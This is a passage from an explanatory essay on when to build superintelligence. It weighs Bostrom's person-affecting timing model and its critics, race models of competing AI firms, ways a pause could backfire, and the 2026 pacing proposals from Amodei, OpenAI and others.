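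People may also care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, a typical value in health economics. This is separate from γ, the curvature for consumption. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. With all three changes, people who face a 20% risk falling by 10% a year wait about 13 months, and people who face a 50% risk wait 8.4 years.

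Many people would surely refuse a 40% chance of death on those terms. But under the formula, even more cautious people should take large gambles. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining life should, before discounting, accept a risk of about 42% to multiply it by 35. They could consistently refuse only if the value of extra years levels off faster than it does in the formula.

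The best date also differs from person to person. With the risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold is 48% for someone with ten years left and 13% for someone with 60. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble, and the old and sick also have less time to wait for better odds. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

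The conclusion could reverse if a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the poor health that usually comes with it. Even in poor health, people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

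### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate and people can launch at any time. In Bostrom's multiphase model, nobody can launch until a capable enough system exists, and safety research speeds up once researchers can study that system directly.

One of his eight scenarios puts the system five years away. Until then, safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 16 months after the system exists, about twice as much as in the five years before.

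| Risk if people launched today | Best pause once the system exists | Best launch date if people can also speed up development |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 4.7 years before the system was due |
| 20% | 9 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 5.7 years after |

In the 20% row, people who keep to the normal schedule launch after almost six years, at a risk of about 9.4%. If they could build the system at once and then paused for 16 months, they would launch four and a half years sooner, at a risk of about 10.5%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

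The advice to pause late is better supported than the advice to hurry beforehand. Bostrom's numbers for safety progress are assumptions, and in his model a rushed system is more dangerous only because safety researchers have had less time. If rushing also leaves developers with a poorer understanding of the system, the advantage of hurrying could disappear. In Gan's scenario, where early safety knowledge protects every later model, pausing immediately did at least as well as pausing later unless much of that knowledge became obsolete.

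Bostrom also considers what people could learn during the pause. In this version, nobody knows how likely the new system is to kill everyone, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. It fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes 80% of the time.

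Even such crude tests help, because people can launch early after a run of passes and keep working after a run of failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly. Expected utility increases in both scenarios. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

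### Children, future generations and consent

Bostrom's paper surprised people who knew him for his work on existential risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation ignores future generations and most of what living people want. He guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

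He has no survey to support this, but others made similar points in the LessWrong thread. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom's model includes none of these wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. But this reply covers only living relatives. No similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom left for a possible later paper on existential risk.

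Another commenter tested how much that wish matters. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The test is crude, and the average doesn't show the real sacrifice, since at Bostrom's death rate about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years. But it shows that a fairly small concern for the future can remove most of the reason to hurry.

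Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the person-affecting view was a poor basis for any public decision. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The timing rule does have this implication, because for a generation that expects no safety progress in its lifetime, r is zero and the threshold is 97%.

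Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He thinks it deserves some influence alongside other views, as one party in a "moral parliament". He also argued that governments already behave more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Habryka's argument is stronger, because the commenter's test shows that even moderate concern for future people changes the date a great deal.

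A further objection is that the model gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom responded that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

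Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient needs to understand the tradeoffs before deciding, so the analysis is useful whoever decides. That is fair, but it leaves open whether a few companies may decide for everybody. Delay raises a milder version of the same problem, because people who die of diseases that AI could have cured may not have agreed to wait.

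Kulveit expected people to quote Bostrom's paper loosely in favor of acceleration despite its caveats, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström blamed Bostrom himself, arguing that the caveats let him disown a reckless conclusion by treating it as merely the result of a calculation.

### Barnett's appeal to the living

Matthew Barnett defends acceleration more directly in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He bases his case largely on what AI could do for billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He says that people hardly ever ask for a justification in terms of the next billion years except in debates about AI. He argues that we should be deeply reluctant to impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for speculative benefits in the distant future.

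This is a reasonable reply to someone whose only objection to speed is the number of people who might live in a billion years, but a weaker one to someone who fears AI will kill them within ten years, since extinction would concretely harm everyone alive. The benefits of speed are also forecasts. Barnett's appeal to people alive today therefore works only if the risk is fairly low or waiting would do little to reduce it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, "fairly low" means below 19% by Bostrom's rule, or below about 6% at the actual death rate.

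### Doubts about the medicine

Bostrom's figures assume that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter in the thread suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get it. If 1% of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the cut-off in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 25%. With only 3,000 beneficiaries, the cut-off would be about one in 80,000.

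The medical gains might also be smaller than he assumes. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life, the threshold in the timing example would be about 6% instead of 19%, and people who faced a 10% risk would wait about four years. Increasing the gain beyond 1,400 years, even to an unlimited lifespan, would raise the threshold by less than one percentage point, because people would still have to survive until the launch.

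Several critics objected that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer. Doctors could use existing AI systems to develop better treatments, and researchers might slow aging without more powerful ones. If such progress doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the threshold in the example would fall to about 10%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging could push the best date back considerably. In his five-year scenario, if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system existed, the best pause for a 50% initial risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress in detail. He told critics that longevity research has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

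Other readers mentioned cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, dying before the launch might not be final, and waiting would do much less harm. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One critic feared that a few powerful people would control an aligned AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Any real chance of a future worse than death lowers the risk that existing people should accept.

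### How this differs from the growth argument

Cowen values faster growth because its benefits compound for people who will live centuries from now. Bostrom's basic argument does not depend on growth. If the only choice were to build superintelligence now or never, one that stopped aging but left output unchanged would justify a risk of up to 97%. If it instead brought explosive growth without extending lives, only a better quality of life could justify the risk, and doubling that quality would justify at most 50%.

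The two arguments also differ on how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. On a person-affecting view, speed matters because people alive today will die during a delay. If the launch risk is 10%, another year of waiting must lower it by about 2.2 percentage points at the death rate Bostrom uses, or about 0.6 points at the actual rate. Under Binder's impersonal rule, a reduction of only 0.09 points is enough.

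A longtermist can't strengthen the growth argument by adding the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. Those deaths are tragic on any view, but a longtermist must weigh them against the future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^15 expected future people, a year of these deaths is about as bad as a six-in-100-million risk of extinction. The deaths justify accelerating AI at a substantial risk of extinction only if future people count for very little.

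New evidence could therefore affect the two arguments differently. If ordinary medicine cured aging, people alive today would have much less reason to hurry AI development, but the growth argument would be largely unaffected. If economists became certain that AI would add only half a percentage point to annual growth, the growth argument would lose most of its urgency, but a 70-year-old hoping for a cure would have as much reason to hurry as before.

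## How competition and imperfect pauses change the calculation

The timing rules in the last two sections are for a single planner deciding when to launch. In reality, several companies in at least two countries choose their own pace, and if a government imposed a pause to slow them down, some might evade it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed also assumes good policy, and rivalry is one of the main reasons to doubt that policy will be good.

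### Why rivals go faster than a planner would

A developer that hurries keeps much of the gain from arriving first and bears very little of the loss from extinction. If a company is worth $1 trillion, one extra percentage point of extinction risk costs its shareholders $10 billion in expected share value. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the added risk to the lives of 10,000 employees brings the total to only $11 billion. The same percentage point costs Americans alone about $34 trillion.

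Even a developer that cared about everyone might race. It may believe its own system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's would have a 12% chance. If the rival is certain to finish, the developer reduces the risk by finishing first, although everyone would be safer if neither finished. This reasoning is tempting because every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals.

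Rivalry also weakens the case for waiting to learn. Investors normally delay an irreversible step when its outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which a player who waits may lose the prize to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes an earlier model in which each competitor can rationally cut safety spending to win, even though this creates a high risk of a calamity that leaves no winner.

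This is awkward for the growth argument, which usually relies on competitive markets for growth. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues that people who see a serious extinction risk in smarter-than-human AI should worry about how market incentives will affect its development, even if they trust markets elsewhere.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

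In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

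In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms race anyway. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the three economists work, the project began with questions about market structure, such as whether there should be only one firm.

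A simpler example shows how such a cutoff can arise, taking market size to be the number of firms, n. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and extinction costs each firm 10. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. The risk from its AGI rises with the square root of the resources it puts into speed, and no firm minds how long AGI takes. When every firm chooses its best response to the others, the risk is

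p = (n − 1)/((n − 1) + 5.5n),

and achieving AGI is worth 1 − 11p to the firm that does it.

| Firms | Extinction risk | Value to a firm of achieving AGI | Value to it if a rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| 3 | 10.8% | −0.19 | −1.08 |
| 5 | 12.7% | −0.40 | −1.27 |
| 10 | 14.1% | −0.55 | −1.41 |

With three or more firms, each would prefer a world without AGI to one in which it wins the race. But no firm can prevent AGI alone. Each can only choose between its own AGI and a rival's, and it always does better with its own.

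Growth might eventually ease the race. In a draft paper with two models, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that competitors whose racing raises consumption stop racing once they are rich enough, though the outcome is still often worse than it could be. The wealth may also come too late, as it may in the argument that rich societies buy more safety. Currie also finds that a developer with a large enough lead can take as much care as a planner would and still win.

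Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If safety helps a firm hire, it puts the firm at less of a competitive disadvantage. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure towards less safety is very real and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field.

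### Changing the incentives

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four policies can improve welfare in some environments. One is consolidation, which in the simple example lowers the risk from 14.1% to 8.3% when ten firms become two, but also gives very few firms enormous power. Another is a commitment device, which lets firms bind themselves to slow down so that none has to fear slowing down alone.

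A government could also enter the race with an unusually cautious project. The world would get a safer system if that project won, but adding a competitor could make the others hurry.

Limiting resources, for example by rationing chips, has a less predictable effect. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Rationing would therefore always delay AGI, but it could make the eventual system either safer or more dangerous. It is hard to tell which side of the critical size today's industry is on, because that depends on how bad each company thinks extinction would be for itself.

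### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The most obvious is that development continues elsewhere, in secret or in the least cooperative countries. If the pause exempts national security, the work may move to the military, which has more interest in destructive uses and less public oversight. Some countries might be tempted to cheat on an international agreement, and others might accuse them of it, perhaps to the point of conflict.

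A pause can also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If computing power doubles every year while training is suspended, laboratories will have four times as much after two years. They could then build a far stronger system at once, without anyone having learned from the weaker systems in between. The same catch-up reduces the growth lost to a pause, so a pause that sacrifices less output may also improve safety less. Lifting restrictions gradually could prevent the jump, or laboratories could use the extra chips for safety research, as in Gan's scenario.

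Stricter enforcement makes evasion harder but creates other dangers. An agency strong enough to find every hidden data center could become an instrument of totalitarian control. A tightly enforced pause is also more likely to become permanent. Whenever the launch date comes, the people in charge may decide "not today", which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but an international body with no competitors could keep postponing.

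A pause can also fail for political reasons. If it comes too early, people may refuse a later one that would help more. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to the people who gave them. Badly designed rules can produce paperwork instead of safety, and a bitter campaign can lead AI companies to play down the risk. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, after which people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth. This argument values growth more for preventing conflict than for raising consumption, but Furman's estimate of how much growth would slow if the data center boom ended is well short of a recession.

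Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a stricter ban that would address some of these problems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a global ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms. The work would then have no lawful place to move to, and much less progress could build up during the ban. But such a ban would also need the heaviest enforcement, which strengthens Bostrom's worries about control and permanence.

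Several dangers of a pause could also arise from an unrestrained race, including military control of AI, concentration of power and conflict between countries. Only the extra danger from pausing therefore counts against a pause. Bostrom himself notes that even a failed campaign for a pause might attract money to safety work as a more acceptable alternative.

### Who does the pausing

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. They differ in how many developers they cover and how they end.

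| Kind of pause | How it ends | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Needs no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent | Too short, since any lead is now a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions and lasting too long |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The countries end it | With inspections, leaves little room for evasion | Permanent relinquishment or global control |

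He finds a voluntary pause by the leader relatively attractive, but it works best when someone has a clear lead, and he thinks it is unclear who is ahead. A government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI. If American and Chinese projects are level, he suggests both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

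### How likely compliance has to be

Suppose a one-year pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point if everyone complied. If rivals continued, the careful developers would fall behind and a careless one would probably finish first, which would raise the risk by half a point. With a probability c that everyone complies, the expected change in risk, in percentage points, is

−1 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5 − 1.5c.

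The pause lowers expected risk only if c, the probability of full compliance, is above one in three. More generally, if full compliance lowers the risk by b and evasion raises it by h, c must be greater than h/(b + h).

The year of delay has other downsides too, but mainly if the pause works, because if rivals continue, AI will arrive at roughly the same time as it would have without the pause. The next table adds these downsides one at a time, assuming a launch risk of 10%.

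| What the decision takes into account | Compliance must be likelier than |
|---|---|
| The change in AI risk only | 33% |
| Also a year of other dangers to humanity, at 0.1% | 35% |
| People alive today, at the actual death rate | 56% |
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | Not worthwhile even with full compliance |
| AI risk, plus a 1% chance that a successful pause becomes a permanent ban that forfeits everything | 83% |

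An impersonal longtermist should therefore worry much more about evasion and permanence than about the lost year. Inspections make compliance more likely and limit the damage if someone cheats. If inspectors would detect a violation within three months and the pause would then lapse, evasion might add only an eighth of a percentage point of risk, and the threshold would fall from 33% to 11%.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

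Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban with no end date because they think superintelligence built in anything like the present way would almost certainly kill everyone. But they seem to favor building it eventually, which would make the ban a very long delay. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition.

Most other proposals are for slowing down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. A month later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated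 AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They reasoned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing everyone down together do not yet exist. In terms of the example above, they wanted to raise c before anyone had to rely on it.

In September, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace and put safety above growth. The laboratories also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen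 (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, has a more specific proposal. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to stop each generation of AI from immediately speeding up work on the next. Researchers could still use the new model to work on safety.

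Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on laboratories to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, during which it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their proposal, laboratories would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

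Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

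A four-month delay could still be valuable. At the rate in Gan's scenario, 126 days of ordinary safety research would reduce all later hazard by about 30%. The same delay would reduce later output by less than 9%, even if AI brought growth of 30% a year. If safety research is much less productive than that, the delay would reduce hazard by much less.

### Too much regulation or too little

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the large companies they are meant to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. This is a fair objection to audits and evaluators if every developer has to pay for them, but a weak one to a waiting period that applies only to the strongest new models. As VandeHei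 and Allen note, however, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and rules covering those would affect the businesses Sacks has in mind.

Sacks's concern is also in tension with the race model. Rules that drove small competitors out of frontier development might lower the risk of catastrophe by leaving fewer firms in the race. People who value competition for the growth it brings would then give up some of that growth for safety.

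Olle Häggström thinks the plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day delay for each of six more generations of models would postpone disaster by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down when the only safe course is to stop. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do, a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, without conditions.

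In the compliance example, stopping alone looks like a mistake because c is close to zero and the risk rises. This result assumes that the company that stops is more careful than those that continue. In the simple race model, where all companies are equally dangerous, going from three companies to two lowers the risk from 10.8% to 8.3%. The dispute between Häggström and Amodei therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic is safer than its competitors and whether its departure would persuade any of them to follow.

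Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The benefits he lists include much faster economic growth and cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this good outcome more than he argues for it. Even if Amodei is right about the benefits, growth is a stronger reason to build AI eventually than to reject a short pause. His argument about authoritarian states bears more directly on a pause, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. He thereby concedes that winning the race would be worthless if the winning system killed everyone.
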